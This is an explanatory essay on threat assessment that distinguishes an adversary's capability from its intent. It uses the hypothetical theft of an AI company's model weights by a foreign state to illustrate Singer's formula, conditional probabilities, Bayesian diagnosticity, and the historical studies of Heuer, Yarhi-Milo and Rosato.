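# Conflating adversary capability with intent in cyber and AI threat assessments

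## What capability, intent and opportunity mean in a threat assessment

A threat assessment is a judgment of who might do harm, how feasible and likely the harm is, and what would follow. Intelligence agencies write them about foreign states, and companies write them about people who might break into their networks. Most are based on capability and intent. Capability is what an adversary can do, given its skills, tools, people and money. Intent is what it has decided or is inclined to do. Many analysts add opportunity, meaning the access, weakness or moment that lets a capable and willing adversary act.

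An analyst might claim that a state could copy an advanced AI model built by a foreign company, or that it will copy the model. To support the first claim, the analyst needs facts about skill and access: whether the state's hackers have got into networks as well defended as the company's, whether the state has or could recruit someone inside the company, and whether it could move a very large file out unnoticed. Even with good answers to all of these, the analyst would know little about the second claim, which also requires evidence about the state's choices: what it wants the model for, what it did when it had similar openings before, and whether anyone has given an order. A third claim, "if this state tried, it would probably succeed", leaves open whether the state will try, even though it sounds like a forecast.

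### Singer's formula

The usual way of putting capability and intent together comes from J. David Singer, an American political scientist, who published "Threat Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma" in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 1958. Singer wrote:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Governments paired capability with intent before Singer did. Vandepeer (2011), in *Rethinking Threat*, a doctoral thesis on how intelligence agencies assess threats, found that British officials assessed Germany in these terms in 1928 and that the CIA was doing the same for the Soviet Union by 1950. Singer added a memorable equation, in a journal that anyone could read.

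The paper was about disarmament. The dilemma in its title is that states arm because they feel threatened, and their arms make other states feel threatened. Under the formula, reducing either capability or intent can break this cycle. According to Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment*, Singer proposed that states hand their weapons over to the United Nations instead of dismantling them. This would reduce capability without requiring states to trust each other's intentions. Greenhough adds that the Cold War threat ended instead through the loss of intent, when the Soviet Union fell. Much of the arsenal survived in Russian hands.

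Multiplying capability by intent makes the threat zero when either factor is zero. Vandepeer quotes an example that the political scientist Richard Betts gave in 1998. Britain and France could each burn several dozen American cities with their submarine-launched missiles, but American warning officers spend no time on the possibility because they know that London and Paris have no such intention. Betts's reverse case was Libya and Iran, either of which might well have tried a nuclear attack if it could, but neither yet could. Some writers add the factors instead, and Övet (2020) cites one such version in *Terörizm Kaynaklı Tehditlerde İstihbarat Kurumlarının Tehdit Değerlendirmesi*, a Turkish article on assessing terrorism. If a friendly nuclear power has a capability of 0.9 and an intent of 0, each on a scale from 0 to 1, adding them wrongly gives a threat of 0.9, while multiplying them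 gives 0.

Because the formula multiplies capability by intent, a discovery about capability should matter more when intent is higher. If an analyst learns that an adversary's capability is 0.8 and not 0.4, the perceived threat rises by 0.04 when intent is 0.1 and by 0.36 when intent is 0.9. If the analyst assumes hostility and sets intent at 1, the perceived threat equals capability. Övet, following two other Turkish scholars, says the Cold War superpowers did this, each assuming the other's bad intentions and assessing only its strength. The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Nobody has real units for intent, and whether the factors are independent enough to multiply is a separate dispute.

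Singer's equation describes perceived threat. Both terms on the right are estimates, so the result can be wrong even when the multiplication is right. Vandepeer cites a comparison of American and British assessments from around 1950, which agreed about what Soviet forces could do but differed about what Moscow meant to do. The Americans inferred Soviet intentions from communist ideology, while the British looked at several factors, Soviet actions above all. The two countries therefore perceived different threats from the same estimated capability. Later users have mostly dropped Singer's qualifiers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a think-tank report on AI and global security, gives the formula as just Threat = Intent × Capability, which makes threat look like a property of the adversary.

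### What counts as capability

The word "capability" is ambiguous, even though capability is supposed to be easier to assess than intent. Sherman Kent, a leading American writer on intelligence analysis during the Cold War, complained that analysts used the word for three different things: a feasible course of action, raw strength, and a talent or ability. Vandepeer also quotes a 1979 study by Frank Stech, who said the word was coming to mean a count of weapons and objected that owning a weapon does not show what its owner can do with it. The US Department of Homeland Security's lexicon for its risk analysts (DHS, 2010) gives a narrower and more useful definition of adversary capability, the ability to attack with a particular method. Under that definition, an analyst who finds that a state has excellent hackers must still say what those hackers can do, by which route and against what sort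 of defence.

Analysts often have to infer capability too. Vandepeer distinguishes measures, which bear directly on a capability, from proxy-measures, which only support an inference about it. When the CIA tried to work out how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had in the late 1950s, it relied heavily on proxies: activity at test ranges, a few photographs from U-2 spy planes, the launch of Sputnik, a halt in the growth of the Soviet bomber force, America's own rate of progress, and what Soviet leaders said about production. Regular satellite photography began in 1961 and let analysts see some of the missiles and launchers. Because estimates of capability can also be uncertain, an assessment that treats capability as fact and intent as guesswork may be wrong about both.

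### Opportunity, and the parallel with criminal law

Singer's formula leaves out the target. An adversary may have the skill and the will to attack but no way in, so later writers added a third factor. Vandepeer gives the extended version as Threat = Intent × Capability × Opportunity and defines opportunity as a favourable time or occasion for the adversary in relation to its target. Opportunity therefore depends on both parties. A careless administrator at an AI company, for example, is an opportunity only for someone who knows of the carelessness and can use it before the company corrects it. Övet thinks adding opportunity amounts to putting the target's weaknesses into mathematical form. The two do overlap, but equating them seems a little hasty, since a weakness can last for years while the occasion to use it comes and goes. Vandepeer also doubts that adding factors brings much clarity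 when the analyst has only a vague picture of the adversary or the target.

Vandepeer compares the three factors to the detective's means, motive and opportunity, but notes a limit to the comparison. Police mostly use their version after a crime, to narrow down the suspects, whereas a threat assessment concerns a future event that may never happen. On any given day, thousands of people have the means, a motive and the opportunity to steal from their employers, but most of them do not steal anything.

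The parallel fails in a second way because motive differs from intent. In criminal law, a motive is a reason someone might have for an act, while intent concerns whether the person meant to do it, and courts treat the two as separate questions. An heir has a motive to kill a rich uncle even if the heir has never considered it. Anyone who applies the detective's list to intelligence work, and puts motive where Singer put intent, weakens the test.

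### Threat, vulnerability, consequence and risk

In ordinary speech "threat" and "risk" are near synonyms. Security analysts keep them apart with a second convention, which the Federation of American Scientists presents as follows:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat here covers the actors, intentions and capabilities that create a path to harm. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses in a system that let the threat take effect, and consequence is the resulting harm. For an AI company, the threat might be a foreign intelligence service, the vulnerability an unvetted contractor, and the consequence whatever the service's government does with the stolen model. These factors can change separately. In the Federation's example, vaccination sharply reduced people's vulnerability to polio, and with it the effective threat, though the virus still exists.

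The Federation calls the equation a heuristic and warns against reading it literally, partly because adversaries adapt to defences. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) is similarly careful, endorsing risk as some function of the three terms rather than specifically their product.

Analysts commonly quantify vulnerability as the likelihood that an attack succeeds, given that someone attempts it. This is the DHS wording, which IADC's drilling-industry glossary reprints in *Vulnerability (degree)*. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers posing as a first-rate intelligence service obtain a company's model in 60 percent of their attempts, and that the chance of a real service making one such attempt this year is 10 percent. The chance of a theft is then 6 percent. Testers can measure the 60 percent success rate, but they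 cannot work out the 10 percent chance of an attempt from it, however many tests they run.

Official sources do not always use "threat" consistently. In its entry for "adversary", DHS states that an adversary may intend to do harm without having the capability, whereas a threat has both. Its entry for "threat", which FEMA's *Definitions* reproduces for emergency managers, is much broader and covers any occurrence, person, entity or action that "has or indicates the potential to harm" life, property or operations. Emergency managers need the broader definition because they also deal with hazards that involve no intent, such as hurricanes. But it also covers a foreign state that has the means to do damage and no wish to do any. An official can then report a threat in the broad sense to a minister who understands it in the strict one, even though both are using the word correctly.

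### Four things people mean by intent

Much of the disagreement about what a state "intends" is disagreement about which of four things the speaker has in mind.

| Sense | What it would mean for a company's AI model | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | The state would gain from having the model | Its economic and military needs; how good its own models are; what the alternatives cost |
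| Standing disposition | Its services tend to take technology of this kind when they get the chance | Past operations; doctrine; what earns an officer promotion |
| Decision | Officials with the authority to do so have chosen to obtain this model | Records of deliberation; sources close to the officials; budgets |
| Order | A service, contractor or proxy has instructions to obtain it, which intelligence officers call tasking | Intercepted instructions; probing of this company's network; approaches to its staff |

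Interest is what a detective would call motive, which strictly is not intent. Almost every government would gain something from almost every valuable secret held abroad. Betts's remark about Libya and Iran concerned disposition, meaning what those states might well have done if they could. Disposition is a general kind of intent, and it supports forecasts about many cases better than a forecast about a single one. Evidence for it includes much more than a list of an adversary's assets. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)* (2024), the British military's doctrine on intelligence, says that knowing the actors and their capabilities is not sufficient, and calls for detailed knowledge of their cultures, fears, perceptions, motivations and history.

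The four do not always follow one another in order. A service with broad instructions to collect foreign technology may target a particular company that no minister chose. A contractor may steal first and look for a buyer afterwards. Leaders may decide on an operation and never order it. A warning that Chinese intelligence will take some future AI model is mostly a claim about interest and disposition, since officials are unlikely to have decided much about a model that nobody has built.

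### The AI and cyber terms

"Copy the model" also needs unpacking, because it can refer to quite different acts.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored in files, and anyone who has the files and enough computing power can run the model without its maker's permission. Stealing the weights is the most literal way to copy a model. It normally requires getting into the systems where the company stores or runs the model, or finding an insider who has access.

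A frontier model is one of the most capable models at the time it is built, so a stolen one may not stay at the frontier for long. The Federation of American Scientists uses "frontier" for highly capable general-purpose systems that can help with coding, planning, scientific reasoning and many other tasks.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and know-how for building better models. They need not be stored in a single file, and an engineer who changes employers may remember some of them. A state that has them still has to train its own model.

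Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, which produces a new model that imitates some of the original's abilities. It requires access to the outputs but not the weights, so an ordinary customer account may provide enough opportunity. A state or company that distils a model has shown an interest in those abilities without a break-in.

Cyber espionage means getting information without permission, usually while trying to stay unnoticed, and the owner keeps the original. A disruptive attack damages systems or stops them working. One example is NotPetya, malware that the Federation describes as spreading automatically and causing disruption far beyond its original target. The UK Ministry of Defence also lists espionage and sabotage separately among the threats that MI5, the domestic security service, guards against. Espionage and disruption require many of the same skills.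 An intruder who has got far enough into a network to copy a file can often delete it as well, so evidence of access alone rarely shows which the intruder intended.

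## How the claim that a state could act becomes the claim that it will

A forecast of theft combines two estimates: how likely the state is to try, and how likely it is to succeed if it does. Written as probabilities:

P(theft) = P(attempt) × P(success given attempt)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a state will seriously try to steal a company's model weights this year, and a 0.8 chance that such an attempt would succeed. The chance of a theft is then 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, or about one in six. The analyst has better evidence for the 0.8, which comes from security tests and past break-ins, than for the 0.2, so he writes mostly about the 0.8 and concludes that the state "would probably succeed". A careless reader takes 0.8 to be the chance of a theft, which is five times the analyst's estimate, even though the analyst has written nothing false.

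The 0.8 may also be too high, because the thieves must get in, find the files, copy them out and avoid discovery until they finish. In *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) describes how people overestimate the probability of scenarios with several steps. If three events are each 70 percent likely, all three happen about 34 percent of the time, and adding a fourth cuts the figure to 24 percent, but people often take a rough average and answer 70. Heuer adds that writing out a detailed scenario makes the event easier to imagine and so makes it seem more probable, an effect that CIA analysts had noticed in their own work. A security team that writes a vivid story of a theft to find gaps in its defences may therefore become more convinced that a theft is coming, even though each added detail makes that exact story less likely.

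### Repeated chances

A 0.16 chance of theft may seem tolerable in a single case but can justify alarm when it is repeated across companies or years. Suppose five companies hold similar models behind similar defences, and each faces an independent 0.16 chance of theft this year. The chance that all five escape is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 0.42, so the chance of at least one theft is about 0.58. The same calculation applies to one company facing that chance each year for five years. On these figures, it is right to say that at least one of the five companies will probably lose its model this year, but not that any particular company probably will.

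The calculation depends heavily on the chances being independent. If the analyst's 0.2 mostly reflects doubt about one decision, such as whether the state's leaders want foreign weights at all, then the risks to the five companies are linked. In the extreme case, the state goes after all five or none. At least one theft is then nearly certain if the state acts, but the probability that it acts is only 0.2, so the probability of at least one theft is about 0.20, not 0.58. Real cases probably fall between independence and this extreme. An analyst who quotes a cumulative figure should say what would make one attempt more or less likely to follow another.

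Even Heuer mistakenly gives an event with a 5 percent chance each month a 60 percent chance over a year, which is the result of adding the monthly chances. If the months are independent, the chance is about 46 percent. He is still right that an official who reads that an attack is unlikely "at this time" may need a plan for the year.

### Five errors on the way from "could" to "will"

A forecaster can also reach "will" without misreading anyone's figures. Several different errors lead there, and they call for different corrections.

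The simplest way to turn "could" into "will" is to drop the "if". "If this service tried, it would probably get the weights" becomes "this service would probably get the weights". The second version is a forecast that treats an attempt as certain, which nobody has argued. This is most likely to happen in headlines and summaries, because the conditional clause is the easiest one to cut.

Another error is to infer intent from capability, as in "this state has thousands of skilled hackers, so it must be planning to take the weights". According to Vandepeer, Singer, whose formula multiplies the two, expected each state's leaders to reason this way about the other side's military, because trusting wrongly could be disastrous. A 1982 US intelligence estimate contains much the same inference, stating that the growth and modernisation of Soviet forces "demonstrates Moscow's intention of dominating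 the regional military balances". Yet Singer pointed out that Britain had formidable forces and did not threaten the United States, so he cannot have thought that capability was enough.

People also infer intent from the value of the target, arguing, for example, that a rival state will come for a model's weights because they cost a fortune to produce. Value gives a state a reason to be interested in the weights, but the state may still not decide to take them. Heuer observes that people and governments overestimate their own importance as the target of others' actions. They infer other people's goals from the effects they know best, which are the effects on themselves. Heuer was discussing how analysts explain past events, so applying his point to forecasts goes slightly beyond what he claimed. Still, a company that has spent years on a model is badly placed to judge how much a foreign intelligence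 service wants it compared with everything else the service could steal or the service's country could build.

A fourth error starts from a premise that may be entirely true, as in "its spies have stolen foreign technology for decades, so they will hack this company for its weights before next summer." The conclusion adds a target, an object, a method and a date, and each addition can only lower the probability. Suppose there is a 0.95 chance that the state will steal some AI secret in the coming year. If it does, suppose there is a 0.3 chance that it steals from this company, a 0.3 chance that it then takes weights rather than something else, and a 0.5 chance that it does so by hacking rather than through an insider. Multiplying these invented figures gives about 0.04. A sceptic who shows that the detailed forecast is improbable has not shown that the state is unlikely to steal any AI secret,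 which is still 0.95 likely in this example.

Finally, a claim can come to sound more certain as people repeat it. For example, a researcher might write that a state may try to steal the weights, a newspaper might report that experts expect it to try, and an official might then cite the newspaper as saying that it will. The researcher's wording is already ambiguous. According to Heuer, a statement that something "could" happen may refer to any probability from 1 to 99 percent. He describes an analyst who had written that a cease-fire "could be broken within a week" and who, when asked for a number, said about 30 percent. A colleague who had helped prepare the article said about 80 percent, although the two had believed they agreed. In an experiment, 23 NATO officers put percentages on such phrases. They broadly agreed on "better than even" but differed widely on most of the others.

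Vagueness alone could weaken a claim as easily as strengthen it, so something else must explain why claims grow stronger. Friedman (2025) offers a possible explanation in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. He collected more than 60,000 probability judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements that the officials rated 90 percent likely to be true were true 58 percent of the time. The officials also tended to accept too many false statements as true, which Friedman connects with the inflation of threats. However, his data are quick survey answers, not finished intelligence assessments, and he cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found them underconfident. Careful review inside an agency may restrain overconfidence, in which case the danger is greater once a claim has left the agency and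 people repeat it without review.

Heuer recommends clarifying vague wording by putting a number or a range after the phrase. A warning about theft needs two such estimates, one for the probability that a state will attempt it and one for the probability that an attempt would succeed. If the warning gives only the probability of success, the reader has to guess how likely an attempt is.

### When capability is evidence of intent

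Inferring intent from capability is sometimes sound. Whether it is sound in a particular case depends on how much more often one would see that capability in a state with the intent than in a state without it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts this exactly:

P(intent given evidence) = P(evidence given intent) × P(intent) ÷ P(evidence)

Suppose, again for illustration, that an analyst starts with a 0.2 probability that a state intends to steal a company's weights, and then learns that the state has a large general hacking force. A state with the intent might have such a force with probability 0.95, and a state without it with probability 0.9, because hackers are useful for so much else. Among 1,000 such states, 190 of the 200 with the intent would have the force, as would 720 of the 800 without it. So 190 of the 910 states with the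 force would have the intent, and the discovery raises the analyst's estimate only from 0.2 to about 0.21.

Now suppose the analyst finds preparation that would be useful only against this target, such as a tool written for the company's own storage software. Suppose also that half of the states with the intent would show such preparation, and only 5 percent of the others would. Then 100 states with the intent and 40 without it would show the preparation, so the probability of intent rises to 100/140, or about 0.71. If every state with the intent attempted the theft, the chance of theft in the earlier example would rise from 0.16 to about 0.57.

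The ratio between the two probabilities, about 1.06 for the hacking force and 10 for the tool, matters much more here than the size of the force or the cost of the tool. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, another chapter of Heuer's book, uses the word "diagnosticity" for what this ratio measures. A doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can tell little about which illness it is. Heuer advises analysts to ask how probable each piece of evidence would be if each of the competing explanations were true. He warns that most of the evidence for a favourite explanation often fits the others equally well.

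The starting probability matters too. Heuer gives an example set in the Vietnam War, in which a pilot reports that the fighter that attacked him was Cambodian. Tests show that he identifies such aircraft correctly 80 percent of the time, but 85 percent of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese. The chance that the attacker was Cambodian is only 41 percent, because mistakes about the many Vietnamese aircraft outnumber correct sightings of the few Cambodian ones. For the same reason, if the analyst had started at 0.02 instead of 0.2, finding the special tool would have raised the probability of intent only to about 0.17.

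Finding no preparation is also evidence. On the figures above, it would lower the probability of intent from 0.2 to about 0.12, assuming the analyst would have noticed any preparation. If the state hides its work and analysts detect only a fifth of it, finding nothing leaves the estimate at about 0.19. Heuer makes the related point that a well-run deception leaves little evidence, so an analyst who sees no sign of one has not disproved it.

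All of these likelihoods are judgments, and the 0.05 is probably the hardest to make. States prepare for operations that they never order, and the more routinely they do so, the weaker a preparation is as evidence that they will act. According to Vandepeer, US warning analysts during the Cold War treated the movement and readiness of forces as the least ambiguous sign of coming war. Intelligence agencies still misread Egypt's preparations in 1973.

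### Objections to multiplying

Unlike Singer's product of capability and intent, the equation for P(theft) is true by the definition of conditional probability, provided that the second term is the chance of success in the attempts the state would make. Errors arise when an analyst estimates the two terms separately and then assumes that one can change while the other stays the same.

States attempt more attacks when success looks likely. *Benefit Cost Analysis for Counter Terrorism*, from the CREATE research centre at the University of Southern California, therefore counts deterrence as a separate benefit of a defence, alongside the attacks it stops and the damage it limits. Suppose a company improves its security and cuts the chance that a state's attempted theft succeeds from 0.8 to 0.4. If the chance of an attempt stays at 0.2, the risk of theft halves, from 0.16 to 0.08. If the improvement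 also deters the state, cutting the chance of an attempt to 0.1, the risk falls to 0.04.

Capability can also affect intent, so evidence that a state has become more capable is some reason to expect more attempts to steal model weights. How much depends on why the state was holding back. Fear of failure will matter less as its skills improve, but better hackers may change very little if the state had no use for the weights or worried about retaliation.

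Attackers also choose when to attack. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object that "the probability that an attack succeeds, given that it occurs" has no definite value until one knows how the attacker makes that choice. A patient attacker waits for good odds and succeeds more often than an impatient one facing the same defences. As an invented example, suppose an attack would succeed with probability 0.9 on one day in ten, when the company's security has lapsed, and with probability 0.2 on the other nine. Testers who choose their days at random will succeed 27 percent of the time, while an intelligence service that can recognise a lapse and waits for one will succeed 90 percent of the time.

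In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30 percent chance of working, or plan B, which has a 60 percent chance. A defender who knows these odds expects B and spends the whole budget on limiting the damage from it. But the attacker can first investigate whether B would work, and 40 percent of the time will find that it would not and switch to A. In their figures, splitting the budget between the two plans is therefore modestly better than defending only against B, saving an expected 576,000 lives instead of 540,000.

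Their article replied to Ezell and colleagues, who saw no fundamental difference between estimating the chance of an attack and estimating the chance of a natural disaster or an engineering failure, since every probability depends on what the estimator knows. Brown and Cox went further in a second reply, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), and argued that defenders cannot produce valid probabilities for actions that depend on knowledge they lack. That seems too strong. A forecaster who knows nothing of a state's secret plans can still give a 20 percent chance of attack in many such cases and find that attacks occur in about a fifth of them. The objection has more force against using a single figure to decide where to put defences. For that purpose, Brown and Cox recommend considering the full range of plausible attack probabilities and choosing the defence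 whose worst result is least bad.

The attacker may also read the defender's estimate. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who makes the defender's ranking wrong by avoiding whatever it lists as most likely. They also imagine one who is unsure what would work and so attempts whatever the defender thinks is most likely to succeed, which makes the ranking right. A published finding that a company could not keep out a capable service could therefore make an attempt more likely.

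Capability can also result from intent. A state that has decided to steal model weights may recruit people and write tools to do it, and an analyst who then scores capability and intent separately is partly counting one decision twice. Some official definitions of intent include part of capability. Vandepeer quotes the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation, the domestic security service, which defined intent as the desire to cause harm together with the adversary's confidence in its capacity to do so. Under that definition, a new hacking tool can raise both scores at once. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff define intent as an aim or design to carry out a specified course of action, "as distinct from capability", which is much better suited to a formula that multiplies the two.

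Intent may also form after a state has gained access. Intruders who entered a cloud provider's network to read diplomats' email may come across a company's model weights and only then decide to copy them. An analyst who found no intent to steal the weights a month earlier could have been right, even though the theft followed. Vandepeer cites two researchers on decision-making, Kurtz and Snowden, who reject the assumption that states always act deliberately. They would have analysts ask what it means that an event happened, rather than what the state intended. Someone still has to decide to copy the files, but that person may be an officer on a night shift, and analysts who study only the leadership's plans will miss the decision.

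A past operation does not prove that a state will act again. Vandepeer criticises agencies for taking each terrorist attack as proof that the group still had both the intent and the capability to attack again. An attack can use up people and resources, and it usually makes the victims tighten security. Similarly, after a theft of model weights, the company might close the route the thieves used, and the thieves' government, which now has the model, may have less reason to steal again until there is a better one.

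Despite these objections, the terms remain in general use. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 works on terrorism risk, found that the literature still centres on threat, vulnerability and consequence. Cox (2008) had argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that methods that multiply the three can lead governments to spend their protective budgets badly. Vandepeer thinks Singer's model is too simple, but would keep it and add the target, the wider environment and the social situation in which an attacker forms. His main complaint is that an analyst who starts from capability and intent must already know whose to assess, and agencies often did not know that a terrorist group existed until it attacked.

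The complaint is weaker against a forecast about a named state, which is known to exist, than against a company's estimate of its overall risk. If the company multiplies capability by intent for each state on its list and then combines the results, its estimate omits thieves who don't work for any of those states.

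## How analysts judge an adversary's intent, and their errors in both directions

Even when analysts know which state they are assessing, they have little evidence of what it intends to do. A satellite can photograph a tank division, but a decision may exist only in the minds of a few people who want to keep it secret. *From the Mind to the Feet* (Kuznar, Astorino-Courtois and Canna, 2011) collects twelve essays on intent for the US military and other agencies. In the foreword, the Pentagon official Hriar Cabayan wrote that nearly everyone in the field thinks intent is essential, yet no coherent body of research addresses it.

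Intent is hard to judge partly because it is secret and partly because it can change quickly. Leaders can change their minds in an afternoon, while a state needs years to build a submarine fleet. If leaders have not yet decided, even a spy in the cabinet would have no decision to report. Leaders can also disguise their intent. A government that plans to attack may say it wants peace, and one that would never attack may mass troops on a border to frighten its neighbour into a concession. States can fake capabilities too, but a convincing fake army usually costs more than a misleading speech.

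Many armed forces deal with this by a rule that commanders should judge an enemy by what it can do, regardless of what they think it will do. The rule suits a battlefield commander, whose enemy is certainly hostile and who could lose everything by guessing wrong about which road it will take. A government faces dozens of states, most of which could harm it in some way but will not, and it cannot mobilise against all of them. If its analysts report only capabilities, someone else has to guess those states' intentions, probably with less information.

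Cynthia Grabo, a US warning analyst for much of the Cold War, argued in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) that warning has to weigh both capability and intent. She doubted that capability was easy to judge, since analysts had repeatedly underrated how well an enemy could move and supply its troops. She also thought that an extraordinary military build-up was often the best evidence of intent available, because governments rarely go to such expense for nothing. Ammunition and field hospitals moved up to a border are much better evidence of intent than the size of the army behind them, and the tool written for one company's storage software is evidence of the same kind.

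### What the archives show about leaders and intelligence services

Keren Yarhi-Milo, then a political scientist at Princeton, studied what evidence governments have used to judge an adversary's intent, meaning whether it was expansionist, content with the status quo, or opportunistic (wanting more power but unwilling to sacrifice much for it). She published the work in a 2013 article in *International Security*, *In the Eye of the Beholder*, and a 2014 book, *Knowing the Adversary*. She examined three cases: British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and American views of the Soviet Union under President Carter and during President Reagan's second term. For the article, she reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

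Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of how observers judge an adversary's intentions. Under the capabilities thesis, they infer intentions from the size and growth of the adversary's forces. Under the behaviour thesis, they look at other actions with serious consequences for the adversary, such as invading a country or joining a binding treaty, because a state would be unlikely to accept those consequences just to mislead. Her own selective attention thesis is that the evidence people notice depends on who they are. Leaders rely on their existing beliefs and on vivid experiences, especially face-to-face meetings. Intelligence services rely on whatever they know most about, which is usually weapons. In each case she checked whether assessments changed with the evidence people supposedly relied on, and whether they cited that evidence to explain their views.

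President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and the US intelligence analysts judged Soviet intent from different evidence. In February 1978 Brzezinski gave Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. He left out Soviet military capabilities, although the Soviet build-up would have helped his hawkish argument. The analysts who wrote the national intelligence estimates relied mainly on the build-up. Their agencies disagreed about whether Moscow was expansionist or merely opportunistic, but they all argued from military strength. Those that thought the Soviet Union stronger also tended to think it more aggressive.

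By mid-1988 Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had decided that Soviet intentions had changed. Soviet troops had begun to leave Afghanistan, Mikhail Gorbachev had proposed competitive elections, and both Americans had come to trust the Soviet leaders they met. The intelligence agencies still regarded Gorbachev's foreign policy as a tactic in the Cold War rivalry, and Yarhi-Milo finds no sign that they revised this view before mid-1989. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, the agencies issued an estimate that still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe. They had overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defence spending, which, in Yarhi-Milo's view, helped to make them overstate Soviet hostility. Some of their reasoning was also circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet capabilities, and then used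 those estimates to infer future intentions.

Analysts who infer intent from capability will exaggerate the danger from a state that looks strong, and they may also miss the danger from one that looks unready. In the 1930s the British Chiefs of Staff judged the risk of war largely by the progress of German rearmament. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be prepared for war before January 1942, but Britain was at war with Germany by September 1939.

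George Tenet, a former director of central intelligence, said that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them". But leaders' personal impressions were not obviously a better guide to intent. Reagan trusted Gorbachev partly because he liked him. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Hitler in September 1938 and came away convinced that Hitler would keep his word, which Hitler broke within six months. In an interview with Princeton Alumni Weekly, Yarhi-Milo described leaders who rely heavily on such meetings and often ignore their own experts.

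She did not examine which kind of evidence is more accurate, because that would require knowing what the German and Soviet leaders really intended. All three cases concern Western democracies judging dictatorships. The British case is also weak evidence about intelligence services, since the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence and the Chiefs of Staff may have counted weapons because that was their job. Both the capabilities thesis and her own predict that intelligence services will look at weapons, so hers does better only because the leaders looked at other evidence.

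Yarhi-Milo studied judgments of a military rival's long-term aims, so applying her findings to a forecast of a single theft is also an extrapolation. An intelligence service that specialises in an adversary's hacking tools may well rely on what it knows about those tools to judge the adversary's intent, but Yarhi-Milo did not test this.

### Whether anyone can know another state's intentions

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, thinks great powers cannot know each other's intentions with any confidence. He summarised his case in a 2015 International Security policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*. Even in democracies, only a handful of people know of plans to use force, and they can lie about them. A state's general goals are not much help either. Historians who have the documents still disagree about whether Imperial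 Germany wanted security or domination, and a state that wants only security may decide to get it by destroying a rival. Peaceful and aggressive states both have reasons to disguise their plans. Even a correct judgment can become outdated when new leaders take over or existing ones change their minds.

Rosato concludes from this that a serious security competition between the United States and China is virtually inevitable if China continues to rise, because each will see the other's strength, remain unsure of its plans, and arm accordingly. His later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), extends the argument to periods when other scholars think great powers trusted each other, including the end of the Cold War. Yarhi-Milo's evidence only partly fits this argument. Reagan and Shultz became fairly confident about Gorbachev's intentions, but Caspar Weinberger, the former defence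 secretary, never did, so the United States' uncertainty was partly disagreement among its officials.

Rosato's standard is also higher than a threat assessment needs. He asks whether a state can be confident that another is peaceful, now and later. Evidence that moves an analyst's estimate from 20 to 70 percent is useful even if it leaves the analyst uncertain. Several weak clues can together have this effect, although Rosato disputes this argument in *Against Optimism*, a chapter of the book. Suppose an analyst starts at 20 percent and finds five independent clues, each twice as likely if the state has the intent as if it does not. The odds rise from 1:4 to 8:1, or about 89 percent. If all five clues come from one source or one deception plan, they may be worth no more than a single clue, which would raise the estimate only to 33 percent. Rosato is right that states deceive, so the analyst's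 main task here is to find out whether the clues are independent.

The time span also matters. Rosato defines intentions as plans about force over the medium to long term, and he accepts that past behaviour may be informative if the same leader has the same goals in the same circumstances. Those conditions are much more likely to hold for the next six months than for the next twenty years. Even over six months they may not hold, and a state can change its conduct without changing its goals. In an exchange of letters about China's aims by Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), one writer argues that Beijing has become more willing to take risks as its capabilities have grown, even if its goals have not changed.

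Costly actions are better evidence of intent than speeches, but they can be misread. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that not all signals are intentional, and that companies may weigh costs differently from governments and have interests that conflict with their home country's. A company's conduct is therefore an uncertain guide to its government's intent.

### Mirror-imaging, and reading acts as character

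Mirror-imaging means assuming that an adversary wants what one would want in its place. In September 1962, US analysts under Sherman Kent judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, largely because they thought the risk was too great. The first missiles had already arrived. Kent later maintained that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had made the mistake, and Khrushchev's forced withdrawal of the missiles supports Kent's view of the risk. But the analysts had been asked to forecast what Khrushchev would do, so they needed to estimate how he saw the risk, even if he was wrong about it.

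Assuming that an adversary will act as we would can produce alarm as easily as reassurance. An analyst who thinks "we would never dare, so they won't" is making the same inference as one who thinks "we would certainly take the opportunity, so they will." In both cases, the analyst ignores the adversary's own needs, fears and alternatives.

Analysts can also go wrong by treating an adversary as too unlike themselves. They explain its acts by its character ("it is an expansionist power") and their own government's acts by circumstances ("we had to respond"). In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the American political scientist Robert Jervis proposed that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, and their behaviour as more centralised and coordinated than it is. According to adambrown.info's study notes, *jervis hypotheses on misperception*, he added that decision-makers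 take too much credit when another state does something they like, and blame its internal politics when it does something they dislike. An analyst with these habits may mistake a clumsy move by one ministry for a step in a national plan.

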